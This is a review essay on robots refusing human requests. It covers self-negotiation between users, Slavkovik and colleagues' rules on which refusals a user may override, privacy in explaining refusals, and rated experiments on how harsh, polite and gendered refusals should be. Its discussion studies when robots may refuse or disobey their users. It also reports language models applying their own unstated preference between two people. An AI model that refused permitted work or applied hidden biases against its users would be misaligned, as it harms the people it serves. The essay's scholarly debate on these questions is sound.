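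Another option is to compare needs. Reichert, Memon and colleagues (2026), in *A Self-Negotiation Framework for Ethical Decision-Making during Task Interruptions in Service Robots*, have a single robot negotiate with itself on behalf of the people who want it. In their example, a robot in a shopping mall is guiding Alice, who has a small child and urgently needs a bathroom, when Bob, who is elderly, asks it to take him to the pharmacy. Each of them has filled in a profile that ranks, from 1 to 5, how much precedence people in various conditions should have. The robot presents one person's case, revealing one condition at a time, and scores it by the *other* person's ranks. The other side gives way only if

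$$\sum_{d\,\in\,\text{conditions revealed}}\text{rank}(d)\;>\;\sum_{d\,\in\,\text{own conditions}}\text{rank}(d)$$

Bob's profile gives a score of 5 to people with a small child and 4 to elderly people. If the robot first reveals that Alice has a child with her, her case scores 5 against Bob's 4, so Bob's side concedes and the robot stays with Alice. Her case also scores higher under her own profile, at 4 + 3 = 7 against Bob's 2.

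The method is appealing because Bob loses by his own standards rather than the robot's. But it gives people a reason to fill in their profiles selfishly. If Bob gave 5 to elderly people and 1 to everybody else, his side would never give way to Alice, and he could still go ahead of anyone whose profile was more generous. Reichert and colleagues assume a cooperative setting. Their safeguards check whether an emergency is real, for instance by scanning a boarding pass, but not whether people's stated moral preferences are sincere.

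Negotiation doesn't settle the choice between the water and the blanket. Neither patient has a condition that counts, so both cases score 0 and nobody gives way. Two patients with identical conditions also tie. The robot then uses a built-in rule such as first come, first served. That seems fair enough for two equal requests, and it gives the robot something true and inoffensive to tell the second patient.

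If designers supply no rule for choosing between people, a language model may apply its own. In *Fairness risk and its privacy-enabled solution in AI-driven robotic applications*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) had three OpenAI models choose a route for a robot delivering a confidential document about leave to one of two equally distant personnel officers. The officers were Tom, who was 25 and Asian, and Mary, who was 55 and American. Over 100 runs, the models consistently sent the robot to Mary, and Liu and colleagues suggest that she seemed more experienced. The test cannot show whether age, gender or background mattered, because all three differed at once, but the choices evened out when the researchers randomised those details before the models saw them. All three models date from 2024, and newer ones may behave differently. The study concerns who receives work, not who receives help,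 but a robot choosing between two patients could show a similar preference without either patient knowing.

Newer models still have difficulty with competing requests. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *LUDIUS*, put models in control of a simulated household robot for a series of simulated weeks. Every model did worst in the week designed around requests that affect several people. The best, GPT-6 Astra, passed 77% of those episodes, compared with 83.5% overall. When two residents want incompatible things, the robot passes if it tells the person making the request about the conflict and proposes a compromise, suggests an order for the tasks, or refuses. It fails if it simply follows the latest instruction. In one episode, Margaret wants a notebook left open where it is, and Arthur then asks the robot to pass it to him so that he can check a departure time. A good reply explains the conflict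 and suggests that he read it where it is. In many conflicts between equals, the robot can similarly avoid refusing anyone outright by saying "after I've brought the blanket" or "you could read it there".

### Which refusals a user may override

An override is a person's authorised instruction to proceed despite the robot's refusal. It differs from "I will catch you" at the table's edge, which gave the robot a new fact, because a person may override a refusal on authority alone.

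Slavkovik and colleagues place overrides at the end of a request's life cycle. The robot checks, in order, whether the request is feasible, whether it is safe, whether it breaks a legal, ethical or social norm, and whether carrying it out would be an efficient use of the robot. If the robot refuses, it gives its grounds, and the user can contest them, which starts another round of deliberation. To override a refusal based on safety or efficiency, the user has to show that they have the authority and accept liability for the consequences. For refusals based on law or ethics, Slavkovik and colleagues also want a structured dialogue about the norm.

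They list which grounds a user may override. The examples here come from elsewhere in their paper.

| Ground for refusing | May the user override it? | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Not feasible | No | The robot's battery is empty |
| Unsafe for the user | Yes | A surgeon wants a risky approach |
| Unsafe for the environment | No | Other workers are near an industrial robot |
| Unsafe for the machine | In an emergency | A passenger tells a taxi to drive off-road |
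| Unethical or antisocial | Yes | Someone wants phishing emails sent |
| Illegal | Yes | A passenger wants an illegal U-turn |
| Inefficient | In an emergency | Another robot will clean the spill later |

The best argument for this list concerns third parties. Slavkovik and colleagues treat nearby workers as part of the environment, and they bar the override because those workers cannot consent to the risk as the operator can. The thirsty patient cannot insist on the water for the same reason, since the other patient would suffer for it.

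But the list does not fit the rest of the paper. Slavkovik and colleagues describe a robot guide dog whose blind owner tells it to go at a green light while a driver is running the red. They group this with the nurse robot as a case where obeying would cause serious harm "to the user or someone else", and they hold that the human should have no choice in either case. The dog's owner is the user, though, and the list lets users override the robot when the danger is to themselves.

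An override doesn't make sense in the guide dog case because the owner doesn't know about the car. People can accept a danger only if they know about it, and at a crossing there may be no time to explain. An override for danger to the user is therefore defensible when the robot has described the danger, the user has understood it, and nobody else would bear it. Slavkovik and colleagues use the example of a surgeon to ask whether people may accept risks to themselves, but this example doesn't meet the last condition because the patient bears the risk. A surgeon may well have the authority to make that decision, but it comes from the patient's consent and the surgeon's training, not from a right to accept risks to oneself.

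The nurse robot is also hard to classify. Slavkovik and colleagues call the example "Priority", and they treat having a more important task as a ground for refusal separate from safety. The list has no row for priority, and the nearest row is efficiency, which users may override in an emergency. If the robot recorded its refusal under efficiency, the patient could try to overturn it by claiming an emergency of their own, but if it recorded danger to another person, the refusal would stand.

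Efficiency is the right label for the water and blanket requests, and the rule works well there because neither patient has an emergency and neither can jump the queue. Difficulties return if both claim an emergency. The scheme is designed for a single user with authority over the robot, and two users with equal authority could keep overriding each other.

### Accepting liability or deferring to shared standards

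The most contentious entries let a user override refusals based on law and ethics. Slavkovik and colleagues regard even autonomous machines as tools that extend a person's will. On that view, a person may require a machine to violate a norm, provided they know they are doing so and accept liability for it. Briggs and colleagues instead want a robot that is judging what is permissible to put the standards of an organisation or of society above what one person intends.

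The strongest case for allowing the override is that rules have unwritten exceptions. In Slavkovik and colleagues' example, a passenger needs to get to a hospital, and the taxi refuses to make an illegal U-turn that would save time. Most people would make the turn and explain themselves later. *Disobedience in Normative Multi-Agent Systems* (Slavkovik, Yu and colleagues, 2026) compares two driverless taxis that speed through a 50 km/h zone. One speeds on an empty road just to arrive sooner, and deserves its fine. The other is carrying a passenger in a medical emergency, and the authorities would probably waive its fine. These taxis choose to speed, but the argument also applies to a passenger who overrides a refusal. Under the law, people can ordinarily break a rule and have their reasons judged afterwards. A machine that makes the violation impossible removes that judgement, and the paper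 warns that replacing norms with unbreakable constraints can violate people's rights and make society less safe.

Briggs and colleagues' case is strongest where the people who would be harmed are absent. A robot's owners and teammates may not be there when someone orders it off a cliff. Liability is a poor substitute for a refusal here, because it compensates people only afterwards, and only if they can find the person responsible and that person can pay. A saboteur would also readily promise to accept liability. Proof of authority would stop some saboteurs, but not an authorised user who is malicious, mistaken or drunk. Members of the public share this worry. Robohub reports that about 60% of the 172 people polled about Jeeves disliked its assumption that the mother's intentions and choices are always good, and that one of the competition's judges asked what would happen if she were intoxicated.

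Matthias Scheutz took a stricter position in *Why robots need to be able to say no* (The Conversation, 2016), writing that "robots should never perform illegal actions". That would rule out the U-turn to the hospital too. Briggs and colleagues' position could allow the turn, since an organisation's own standards can include exceptions for emergencies. They also recognise that norms, and the weight people give them, vary between cultures, which raises the question of whose standards a robot should follow when its owner, its user and the local law disagree.

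The two sides disagree less about the cliff case than they seem to. Slavkovik and colleagues would let a user sacrifice the robot only in an emergency, and like the other side, they ask who owns it. The two sides do disagree about cases like the phishing emails. Slavkovik and colleagues would apparently let a user who accepts liability override the robot's objection that sending the emails is wrong, even though the people who would lose money have not agreed to this. They also rank their examples by how acceptable it would be to reject the robot's refusal. In that ranking, insisting on the phishing emails is more acceptable than insisting on the U-turn to the hospital, which can hardly be what they intend.

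Their own argument about nearby workers supports a better rule. If people who cannot consent to a physical risk should be safe from an override, so should people who cannot consent to fraud or to a search of their wallet. Accepting liability would then be enough to override a refusal to make a U-turn on an empty street, where the passenger can pay the fine and the risk to others is slight. It would not be enough when a norm protects a particular person who stands to lose from the act. This rule keeps most of the liability view's appeal while still letting the robot refuse in the cases that matter most to Briggs and colleagues.

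### What a truthful reason gives away

A robot that refuses one person because of another has to decide how much to reveal about the other. *ICRA Roboethics Challenge 2023 Intelligent Disobedience in an Elderly Care Home* (Paster, Rogers and colleagues, 2023), an entry to a robot ethics competition, describes a case where this problem comes up. Mohammed, a resident with respiratory problems and depression, asks a robot for a bag that probably contains cigarettes, in a home where smoking is forbidden. The robot declines, asks if it can help him relax another way, and suggests meditating, chewing gum or talking to a nurse. If a visitor made the same request, Paster and colleagues think it would be enough to reply that smoking is not allowed. Because the robot adapts its refusal to what it knows about each person, anyone who overheard both replies could guess that it knew something about Mohammed.

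Paster and colleagues note that explaining a refusal may breach another resident's privacy, and they acknowledge that their framework gives no explicit guidance for users whose goals conflict. The privacy risk is greater in the later Tufts system, which takes its reasons directly from its rules. If the rule that blocks a request refers to a patient's cardiac arrest, an honest explanation will reveal it.

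Researchers disagree about how much a robot should tell one user about another. Reichert and colleagues require that users never learn about one another's conditions. Kim and colleagues allow more disclosure at home. In their model answer to a resident who wants the air conditioning on, the robot says, "B has a cold and is in the living room," and offers to cool another room. Housemates would probably know about the cold already, but the same sentence on a hospital ward would reveal a patient's illness to a stranger.

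*Cases for Explainable Software Systems* (2021) notes that people whose commands lose out to another user's goals may be confused unless the system explains why. Reichert and colleagues cite user studies in which people accepted interruptions more readily when these were framed as benefiting another user. The robot can explain the delay without revealing the other person's name or diagnosis. "Someone else needs me urgently" is true, and it tells the patient why the water has to wait.

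*An Information-Flow Perspective on Explainability Requirements* (2025) works out a similar compromise for an auction. A losing bidder should be able to find out why they lost, but not who beat them. Showing everyone all the bids would explain the loss but expose the other bidders. The solution is to announce that a first bid has come in without revealing whose it was. This works only if the bid could have come from several people. If a robot in a room with two beds refuses a request because of "someone else", the person who asked can tell that it was the person in the other bed.

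Even declining to explain can reveal information. In one of Kim and colleagues' episodes, the small model Gemma 4 26B-A4B wrote a reply to Arthur: "I'm not authorized to discuss Margaret's plans." It never issued the command to speak, so he heard nothing, but he would have learned from the reply that Margaret had plans. GPT-6 Astra did better by suggesting that he check with Margaret, which let her decide what to tell him. In episodes about secrets, a robot fails if it reveals the secret, hints at it or lies about it, so referring the person to whoever owns the information is often the best reply.

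That doesn't work when the other person is unconscious. It also conflicts with the conditions for an override. Slavkovik and colleagues want a robot that refuses for efficiency to give enough detail about its other responsibilities for the user to judge whether insisting would be reasonable. On a ward, those details are other patients' medical needs. A patient who hears only that someone else needs the robot cannot tell whether overriding it would leave that person without a blanket or lead to their death. This is a good reason to give the override to a nurse, who may know both patients' conditions, rather than to either patient.

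## Rated experiments on politeness and proportion

A robot that refuses a request also has to choose how sternly to speak. Researchers at the Colorado School of Mines have proposed that the harshness of the refusal should match how wrong the request is. It would be absurd to scold a patient for asking for water during someone else's cardiac arrest, since the patient has done nothing wrong. But a cheerful "Maybe later!" would be a strange reply to a visitor who tells the robot to look through a patient's handbag. The researchers tested their proposal by asking people to rate short exchanges between a person and a robot.

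### Why harshness might need to match the wrong

In *Tact in Noncompliance*, Jackson, Wen and Williams (2019) hypothesise that when a robot refuses a command on moral grounds, the best refusal carries a face threat proportional to how wrong the command is (the proportionality hypothesis).

Their case for it rests on the harm they expect when a robot misjudges its tone. People hold robots to social norms as well as moral ones, so a robot that scolds someone over a trifle upholds one norm by breaking another, politeness. Jackson and colleagues expect such a robot to lose trust and esteem, as a rude person would. A robot that is too gentle about a serious wrong still refuses the request, but its mildness may suggest that the request was nearly acceptable, and people may think less of the robot for that. Hanson, Briggs and colleagues add in *Stealing Is Wrong... and Too Hard to Pull Off Successfully*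 (2025), a review of the field, that people see a well-judged rebuke as a chance for the offender to reflect and improve.

The danger of harshness and the danger of mildness are separate predictions, and an experiment could confirm one without the other.

### How much blame a request deserves

The severity of a wrong is only a rough guide to how much reproach the person deserves. Malle, Guglielmo and Monroe (2014), in *A Theory of Blame*, distinguish judging that an act is wrong from blaming somebody for it. Their "path model" sets out the questions that people work through on the way to blame:

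1. Did something happen that violated a norm?
2. Did a person or group cause it? If not, there is nobody to blame.
3. Did they do it intentionally?
4. If they did, what were their reasons? Blame is slight if the reasons justify the act and greatest if they don't.
5. If they didn't, should they have prevented it, and could they have?

Suppose the visitor wants the robot to search the handbag for an inhaler because the patient is struggling to breathe. The request is intentional, but the reason justifies it, so the visitor deserves little or no blame. A visitor who is after cash deserves a great deal of blame, yet a robot that set its tone by the act alone would speak to both visitors in the same tone. A new volunteer who tells the robot to read out a chart, unaware that it is confidential, violates a norm unintentionally and deserves blame only if they should have known and could have found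 out.

Briggs and colleagues want robots to use a model of this kind to word refusals. The robot would estimate how much blame it would deserve for obeying and how much the person deserves for asking. It would then decide how much of that blame to express, which may be less than the person deserves if the robot lacks the social standing to say more. It would also predict how much blame it would attract for refusing and for embarrassing the person. Finally, it would choose whom to fault, since saying that the person is bad for asking directs much more blame at the person than saying that it would be a bad robot if it obeyed.

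Malle and colleagues also explain why harsh words are risky. Blame can hurt, so people expect anyone who expresses it to have grounds for it, or "warrant". *Cognitive Blame Is Socially Shaped*, a later statement of the path model, says that communities set standards of evidence for blame to limit the harm it does. An article in In-Mind, a psychology magazine, points out that people tend to reject unwarranted blame, and that someone who blames too harshly may be blamed for it in turn. A robot that hears only "Look in her handbag" usually doesn't know the reason for the command, so it seldom has the warrant for a strong reproach. Briggs and colleagues accept that a robot in this position may have to soften its reply or ask for more information.

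Some evidence suggests that people connect harsh words with serious wrongs. Voiklis, Cusimano and Malle (2014), in *A Social-Conceptual Map of Moral Criticism*, had 300 people interpret sentences of the form "He berated her for the bad thing she had done", with 28 different verbs. Each group of 30 answered one question about every verb, such as how bad the offence was or how strong the critic's emotion was. Verbs that implied stronger emotion generally also implied a worse offence, but people judged such criticism less socially acceptable. Listeners may therefore infer from a harsh rebuke that the offence was serious and still disapprove of the rebuke.

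*On the Perception of Moral Standing to Blame* notes that earlier work on blame contains relatively little about who is entitled to blame others. This gap matters for robots because the path model can help them estimate what blame a person deserves, but not whether people will accept that blame from a machine.

### A formula for proportion

Wen and Williams (2022), in *Hidden Complexities in the Computational Modeling of Proportionality for Robotic Norm Violation Response*, tried to write the trade-off down as mathematics. They call their model naive and use it mainly to find out what it leaves out. The value of a reply *A* is the sum of a moral part and a social part:

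$$U(A)=U_{\text{moral}}(A)+U_{\text{social}}(A)$$

The moral part measures how far the reply corrects people's beliefs about how serious the wrong is:

$$U_{\text{moral}}(A)=\sum_{i=1}^{n}\Big(|S_a-S_i|-|S_a-S_c|\Big)$$

There are *n* people listening, including the one who made the request. *S*ₐ is the actual severity of the wrong, *S*ᵢ is how severe person *i* believed it to be beforehand, and *S*꜀ is the severity that the reply conveys. The reply does good if it brings people closer to the truth and harm if it takes them further away. The social part is the cost in face:

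$$U_{\text{social}}(A)=-\sum_{i=1}^{n}I_i\,F(A)$$

*F*(*A*) is the face threat of the reply, and *I*ᵢ is how much the requester cares about looking good to person *i*.

In an example with made-up numbers, a student asks a robot to look in a classmate's wallet while one other person is listening. The actual severity is 8 out of 10, but the student thinks it is 2 and the bystander thinks it is 6. A rebuke conveys a severity of 8 and has a face threat of 4, while a gentle question conveys 3 and has a face threat of 1. The importance *I* is 0.5 for each listener. The rebuke scores (6 − 0) + (2 − 0) − 4 = 4, and the question scores (6 − 5) + (2 − 5) − 1 = −3, so the robot should rebuke the student. The question scores poorly mainly because it misleads the bystander, whose estimate was already close.

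If the student only wants a hint in a game, the severity might be 3. If the student thinks it is 0 and the bystander thinks it is 3, the question scores 3 + 0 − 1 = 2 and the rebuke scores −2 − 5 − 4 = −11. The lesser wrong therefore gets the gentler reply, as proportionality requires.

It also has some odd consequences. People's initial beliefs affect only whether speaking is better than silence, not which reply is best, because *S*ᵢ is the same for every reply. If the requester cares equally about everyone in the audience, its size doesn't affect the choice of reply either. A bigger audience multiplies the benefits and drawbacks alike, so the robot would rebuke someone in front of twenty colleagues as readily as in private.

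Wen and Williams suspect that face threat grows more slowly than the audience, since it makes little difference whether 102 or 112 people see someone lose face. Accounting for this alone would make matters worse, because the face threat of a public rebuke would level off while the benefit of correcting listeners kept growing, so the robot would be harsher in front of a crowd. They also suggest giving less weight to correcting bystanders, which would counteract this effect.

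They also point out that the formula leaves out the victim, who may welcome the robot's support or resent losing the chance to answer for themselves. It also counts all loss of face as harmful. In Confucian ethics, shame can help a wrongdoer improve, but a robot that gave this benefit much weight might look for people to shame in public. Wen and Williams did not test the formula on anyone, so experiments are still needed to find out whether people want proportionate responses from a robot.

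### A game hint and a look in a wallet

Jackson and colleagues ran the first of these experiments in 2019, and Briggs and colleagues later summarised it. The 58 viewers, recruited online in the United States, watched Pepper, a humanoid robot about 120 centimetres tall, teach two students the game Battleship. One student left to take a phone call. The other then asked Pepper either to give a hint about how to win or to check whether the absent student's wallet had money in it.

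Pepper replied with a question or a rebuke. In the wallet case, the question was "Are you sure that you should be asking me to look in her wallet?" and the rebuke was "You shouldn't ask me to look in her wallet. It's wrong!" Both replies found fault with the request, so the experiment does not show how people would respond to a robot that spoke only about what it could not do.

Viewers rated harshness from 0 to 100, where 50 meant just right. They also rated how likeable the robot was, and Jackson and colleagues compared these ratings with ratings from before the request.

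| Request and reply | Harshness | Bayes factor | Change in likeability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hint, question | About right | 1.43 | No clear change |
| Hint, rebuke | Too harsh | 88,850 | Fell (Bayes factor 96) |
| Wallet, question | Not harsh enough | 2.65 | No clear change |
| Wallet, rebuke | About right | 2.96 | No clear change |

The pattern matches the hypothesis, but only one of the four harshness results is strong. The study provides strong evidence that people dislike a rebuke for a trivial request, but only weak evidence (a Bayes factor below 3) that they find a gentle question too soft for a serious one. Jackson's doctoral thesis, *Agency and Influence* (2022), reports a follow-up with a smaller Nao robot, in which the request and the reply again both affected how harsh the robot seemed. Jackson, Williams and Smith (2020) also examined whether gender changes such judgements.

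The likeability results fit the hypothesis less well. Jackson and colleagues had expected people to like the robot best when its reply matched the request. The reply did affect likeability, with a Bayes factor of 9.5, but there was no sign that its effect depended on the request. The gentle question did not make the robot less likeable, even when the student wanted to look in the wallet. Jackson and colleagues sensibly concluded that a robot should err on the side of lower face threat. The likeability results therefore support mild replies more than proportionate ones.

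They also asked viewers whether it would have been permissible for Pepper to obey. Pepper's reply made no difference to the answers, although they had expected the rebuke to make viewers stricter. This weakens the worry that a mild refusal condones the request, at least when it still signals disapproval, as Pepper's question did.

Some of the other ratings are puzzling. Viewers rated Pepper both too polite and too direct, at nearly 60 on each scale, before anyone had asked it for anything improper. The question about the wallet then raised its politeness rating to 67. Jackson and colleagues suspect that viewers may have found the robot's ordinary way of speaking too direct, or that their measure of directness was flawed.

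### Four ways to word a refusal

A question and a rebuke differ in several ways at once. Mott, Fanganello and Williams (2024), in *What a Thing to Say!*, wanted to know which kinds of politeness suit a robot, and wrote one reply for each of Brown and Levinson's four strategies:

- Bald on record means saying the thing plainly, with nothing to soften it. The robot said, "No, that is absolutely wrong. Your request is unacceptable."
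- Positive politeness appeals to the listener's wish to be liked, through friendliness and talk of belonging to the same group. The robot called the person "friend", suggested they were impatient for their teammate's return, and asked, "Well, aren't you trying to get us written up today?"
- Negative politeness respects the listener's wish to be left alone, through formality, apology and appeals to rules. The robot apologised and said it had a duty to remind the person that "on this team, we don't ask such things."
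- Off record means hinting, so that the speaker never quite makes the criticism. The robot said, "I'm surprised you asked that! What a thing to say."

Mott and colleagues class the bald and negative strategies as direct, and the positive and off-record ones as indirect.

The replies were part of a story in which two people, Sam and Riley, are building a circuit with a robot that keeps the time and gives out codes for collecting their pay. While Sam is in the restroom, Riley asks the robot to do one of four things: hand over Sam's pay code or otherwise interfere with it, cheat on the time, agree that Sam is incompetent, or help with a harmless prank. Thirty-one students each played Riley in a room with a Furhat, a robot with a talking face. A laptop prompted them to make the requests, and they rated all 16 combinations of request and reply from 1 to 7.

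The students were few, young and from one engineering university. In *We Don't Ask Such Things* (2026), Mott, Smith and colleagues therefore repeated the experiment online with 200 people, nearly all North American, whose average age was 39. These participants watched four videos of about ten seconds each instead of playing Riley. Each request and each reply appeared in one of the four videos.

The table gives the average ratings, with the 2024 students first and the 2026 online participants second.

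| Strategy | Harshness (7 = extremely harsh) | Match to request (4 = matched) | Appropriateness | Effectiveness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bald on record | 4.95 / 3.83 | 4.02 / 3.75 | 5.11 / 5.76 | 5.32 / 5.17 |
| Positive politeness | 3.27 / 3.18 | 3.30 / 3.39 | 4.62 / 5.24 | 4.12 / 4.63 |
| Negative politeness | 2.19 / 2.25 | 2.77 / 2.90 | 5.85 / 6.14 | 5.00 / 5.13 |
| Off record | 2.93 / 3.13 | 2.89 / 3.35 | 4.62 / 5.14 | 3.65 / 4.05 |

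Both groups thought the two direct replies would deal with the request more effectively than the two indirect ones, and both rated the formal apology as the most appropriate reply. In the replication, the Bayes factors for the direct replies being more effective ranged from 14 to hundreds of millions, which is much stronger evidence than the 2019 study had for most of its results.

The robot's hint seemed harsher than its formal apology, although hinting is supposed to be the gentlest strategy and often is in human conversation. Mott and colleagues suspect that the hint came across as passive-aggressive because the Furhat couldn't say the line in the light tone it needs.

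The replication also included an open question about what else people would want to know if they were judging the robot in a real workplace. Five of the 200 participants commented on its choice of words. One complained that it sometimes gave neither a yes nor a no, and wondered how a teammate could tell which it meant. Another thought it knew the morally correct answers but missed the right emotional tone, and would not want to work with it. These comments help to explain the ratings, but five people are too few to establish how common such complaints are.

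Mott and colleagues also advise designers to avoid indirect language because it feels unnatural from a robot, but their naturalness ratings don't support that reason. All four replies scored between 4.58 and 4.91, and the Bayes factor of 0.24 is moderate evidence that the strategy made no difference to naturalness. People seem to have found the hint inappropriate and ineffective, but no less natural than the other replies.

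The complaint about the missing yes or no points to a weakness in the comparison. The bald reply begins with "No", and the formal one states a rule that plainly excludes the request, but the friendly reply and the hint contain no clear refusal. People may therefore have marked them down for being unclear rather than for being friendly or indirect. In the friendly reply, the robot also accuses Riley of trying to get the team into trouble, which makes the reply less friendly. A warm refusal can be clear, for example "I'd love to see you two win, but no, I can't take time off the clock." Neither experiment tested one like it, and with a single sentence for each strategy, it is hard to tell whether people disliked the strategy or the sentence.

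### Bounded proportionality and the missing interaction

Mott and colleagues used the 2024 results to propose what they call bounded proportionality. Under this proposal, a robot should still match its harshness to the seriousness of the request, but only by choosing between direct wordings. It should refuse bluntly when the request has material consequences, such as tampering with pay, and use the formal apology when the damage is social or emotional. It should never use hints or chumminess.

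The replication gives good support to the restriction to direct wording, but not to proportionality. If harshness should match the wrong, then the best wording should depend on the request, which statisticians call an interaction. Mott and colleagues tested for one using the question that asked people whether the reply was too polite or too harsh for the request. The Bayes factor was 0.046, which means the data were about 22 times as probable without an interaction as with one. The 2024 study had produced much the same result. In both papers they conclude that the proportionality hypothesis, as they had formulated it, was not supported.

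They attribute this to the four requests covering only part of the range of possible wrongs. Sneezing loudly is more trivial than any of them, and slapping someone or using hate speech is worse. They argue that people would notice when the robot was too harsh or too soft if the cases were more extreme.

This is only partly convincing. Online participants rated the pay-code request 6.5 out of 7 for wrongness, which leaves little room on that scale for anything worse. The prank scored 3.6, so the experiment lacked innocent requests, like the patient's request for water. It also lacked harsh replies. Even the bald refusal averaged only 3.8 for harshness in the replication, just below the middle of the scale, so the experiment can't show much about the harm of being too harsh.

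There is a simpler explanation for the missing interaction, which is that on this scale proportionality does not predict one. The scale runs from "far more polite" than the request deserved to "far more harsh", with a perfect match at 4. If *h* is the harshness of the reply and *d* is the harshness that the request deserves, the rating should be roughly

$$\text{rating}=4+h-d$$

Replacing the formal apology with the blunt refusal raises *h* by the same amount whatever Riley asked, and making the request worse raises *d* by the same amount whatever the robot said. The two effects add up, so there is no interaction between them. The distance from a perfect match, |*h* − *d*|, is a different measure, and it does depend on the combination of request and reply.

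If the effects add, the replication's averages imply a rating of about 4.3 for bluntly refusing the prank and 3.2 for bluntly refusing to tamper with the pay code. The same words come out slightly too harsh for the prank and too soft for the tampering, as proportionality predicts. The 2019 harshness scale was built in the same way, and its data also favoured two separate effects without an interaction. Jackson and colleagues counted that pattern as support for proportionality, but the later papers counted it as evidence against it.

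This makes the hypothesis defensible as a description of what people think a request deserves, but not as advice on which wording will be best received. The appropriateness and effectiveness scales run from bad to good, so proportionality does predict an interaction on them. The 2024 study found one on each, with Bayes factors of 34 for appropriateness and 13 for effectiveness. The students rated the blunt refusal about as appropriate as the formal one when Riley wanted the pay code (5.77 against 5.87), but much less appropriate when Riley only wanted the robot to disparage Sam (4.45 against 5.68).

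The replication did not reproduce this. For effectiveness, the Bayes factor was 0.12, so the data were about eight times as probable without an interaction as with one. For appropriateness, it was 1.28, which is inconclusive. Mott and colleagues conclude that people prefer bounded proportionality whatever the request, but that is too strong for appropriateness. Their conclusion is also hard to reconcile with the proposal, because a robot doesn't need to switch between two wordings if one works best for every request.

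The studies' results may differ because of their designs. Each student heard all four replies to the same request and could compare them. Online participants saw each request only once, so nobody could compare a blunt refusal to tamper with the pay code with a formal one. Jackson and colleagues had shown their viewers every pairing to allow such comparisons. The replication's larger and older sample makes its averages more trustworthy, but its design is less suited to testing whether people want harshness to vary.

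The replication's figures suggest that a robot could do well by always using the formal apology. People rated it about as effective as the blunt refusal (5.13 against 5.17) and somewhat more appropriate, although they judged it milder than the requests deserved. They seem to approve of a robot that responds more mildly than it would be entitled to, provided that the refusal is clear. This fits the 2019 advice to err on the mild side, and also suggests that a robot should be mild by being formal and apologetic rather than vague.

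A fixed formula would ignore the circumstances that matter in the blame account. About 65 people in the replication wanted to know more about the context or how the robot took it into account. One wrote that the robot would be justified in replying more harshly if Riley had a history of such requests, and that a politer response would suit a first offence. None of the experiments varied the requester's history or reasons, so they cannot show how much these should affect the robot's tone.

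### What onlookers cannot tell researchers

The people who rated the videos could judge whether Riley deserved the reply, but not how it felt to receive it. The students in the 2024 study came closer to that experience because the robot addressed them directly. But they were making requests assigned to them on a laptop, so a rebuke did not expose anything they really wanted.

This matters because the requester knows why she is asking, and an onlooker may not. The student who asks about the wallet may mean to take the money, or she may want to find out if her friend can pay for the bus. If her reason is innocent, a rebuke that seems fair to onlookers will seem unwarranted to her, and on Malle and colleagues' account she is likely to reject it. Wen and Williams suggest that onlookers may also take satisfaction in seeing a wrongdoer called out. Their ratings could therefore make blunt refusals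 look more acceptable than they are to the people who receive them.

The effectiveness scores need the same caution, because they measure how likely people thought the reply was to deal with the request. Nobody observed whether a real person in Riley's position gave up, argued or asked again. None of the three experiments measured trust, and a robot that seems appropriate to a stranger watching a video may still annoy a colleague who works with it. Jackson and colleagues recognised that people may view a robot differently when they share a room with it, and hoped their results would guide in-person experiments.

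For some questions, though, onlookers are the right people to ask. Other people are often present when a robot refuses a request in an office or on a hospital ward, and one argument for proportionate refusals is that bystanders learn from the robot's tone how serious the request was. Viewers' ratings are directly relevant to this argument, and so far they suggest that bystanders notice a misplaced rebuke much more readily than a refusal that is too gentle.

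## Experiments on the robot's gender, role and right to rebuke

Pepper, the robot that refused to look in the wallet, has a feminine voice, a narrow waist and a lower half shaped like a skirt. People often judge blunt speech more severely when it comes from a woman, so viewers may have found Pepper's words harsher because the robot seemed female. Jackson, Williams and Smith (2020), in *Exploring the Role of Gender in Perceptions of Robotic Noncompliance*, said the earlier work had overlooked this, and repeated the experiment with a robot that they could present as male or female.

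### The same rebuke from Bob and from Alice

They used a Nao because they thought its body was less clearly gendered than Pepper's. Half of the viewers saw it as Bob, with a male synthetic voice and blue subtitles, and half as Alice, with a female voice and pink subtitles. The student who asked for the hint or the look in the wallet was a man for some viewers and a woman for others. The robot answered with nearly the same question or rebuke as Pepper, and each viewer again saw both replies to both requests.

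Jackson and colleagues analysed ratings from 118 Americans recruited online, 64 men and 54 women, and drew three tentative conclusions:

- People respond better to refusals from a male robot than from a female one. This rests mainly on the male viewers, who tended to like Bob more after a rebuke and Alice less.
- People respond better when the robot refuses a man than when it refuses a woman. Viewers found the robot too polite when it refused a man.
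- People respond better when genders match. Viewers found a robot of their own gender less harsh, and women tended to prefer a robot that refused somebody of its own gender.

The result for refusing men was roughly the opposite of what the researchers had predicted. They had expected viewers to side with a man the robot refused, because people associate masculinity with power and entitlement. They later explained this by suggesting that people hold men more responsible for wrongdoing and see women as more deserving of protection.

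The effect sizes are partial eta squared, which is the share of the variation in ratings that a factor accounts for after excluding variation due to the other factors. The men-only and women-only rows come from separate analyses, so they are only roughly comparable with the other rows.

| What made a difference | Rating | Partial eta squared |
|---|---|---|
| Request (hint or wallet) | Harshness | 0.403 |
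| Reply (question or rebuke) | Harshness | 0.196 |
| Robot's gender combined with reply, men only | Likeability | 0.146 |
| Match between robot and requester, women only, after the question | Likeability | 0.090 |
| Requester's gender | Politeness | 0.082 |
| Match between robot and viewer | Harshness | 0.064 |
| Requester's gender combined with request | Harshness | 0.042 |

The student's request and the robot's response affected harshness far more than anyone's gender did. The evidence on gender is also weak. Dividing 118 people by the gender of the robot, the requester and the viewer gives eight groups of about 15. When Jackson and colleagues compared individual pairs of conditions, most of the differences behind the conclusions about Bob and Alice and about matching were not statistically significant.

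The number of tests is a further problem. An experiment with five factors has 2⁵ − 1 = 31 possible effects on each rating, and 28 of them involve gender. Over four ratings, that makes 112 tests for a gender effect. At the usual 5% threshold, five or six would be significant by chance even if gender made no difference. The main analyses report five. Three of these are strong enough that chance alone would produce only about one like them, so gender may well matter somewhere, but the study does not reliably show where.

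The conclusion about matching also fits poorly with a 2009 experiment that the paper cites, in which people tended to rate a robot of the opposite sex as more credible and trustworthy.

The evidence on wording is much firmer. As in the Pepper study, viewers found the rebuke too harsh for the hint. They also found the question not harsh enough for the wallet, and here the evidence was strong (p < 0.001), unlike in the Pepper study. So onlookers notice when a robot is too gentle about something serious.

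### Answering sexist abuse

Katie Winkle and others asked whether a female robot could do well by breaking the expectation that it should be meek. A 2019 UNESCO report had criticised digital assistants with female voices for putting up with abuse, and warned that they could teach people to expect the same of women.

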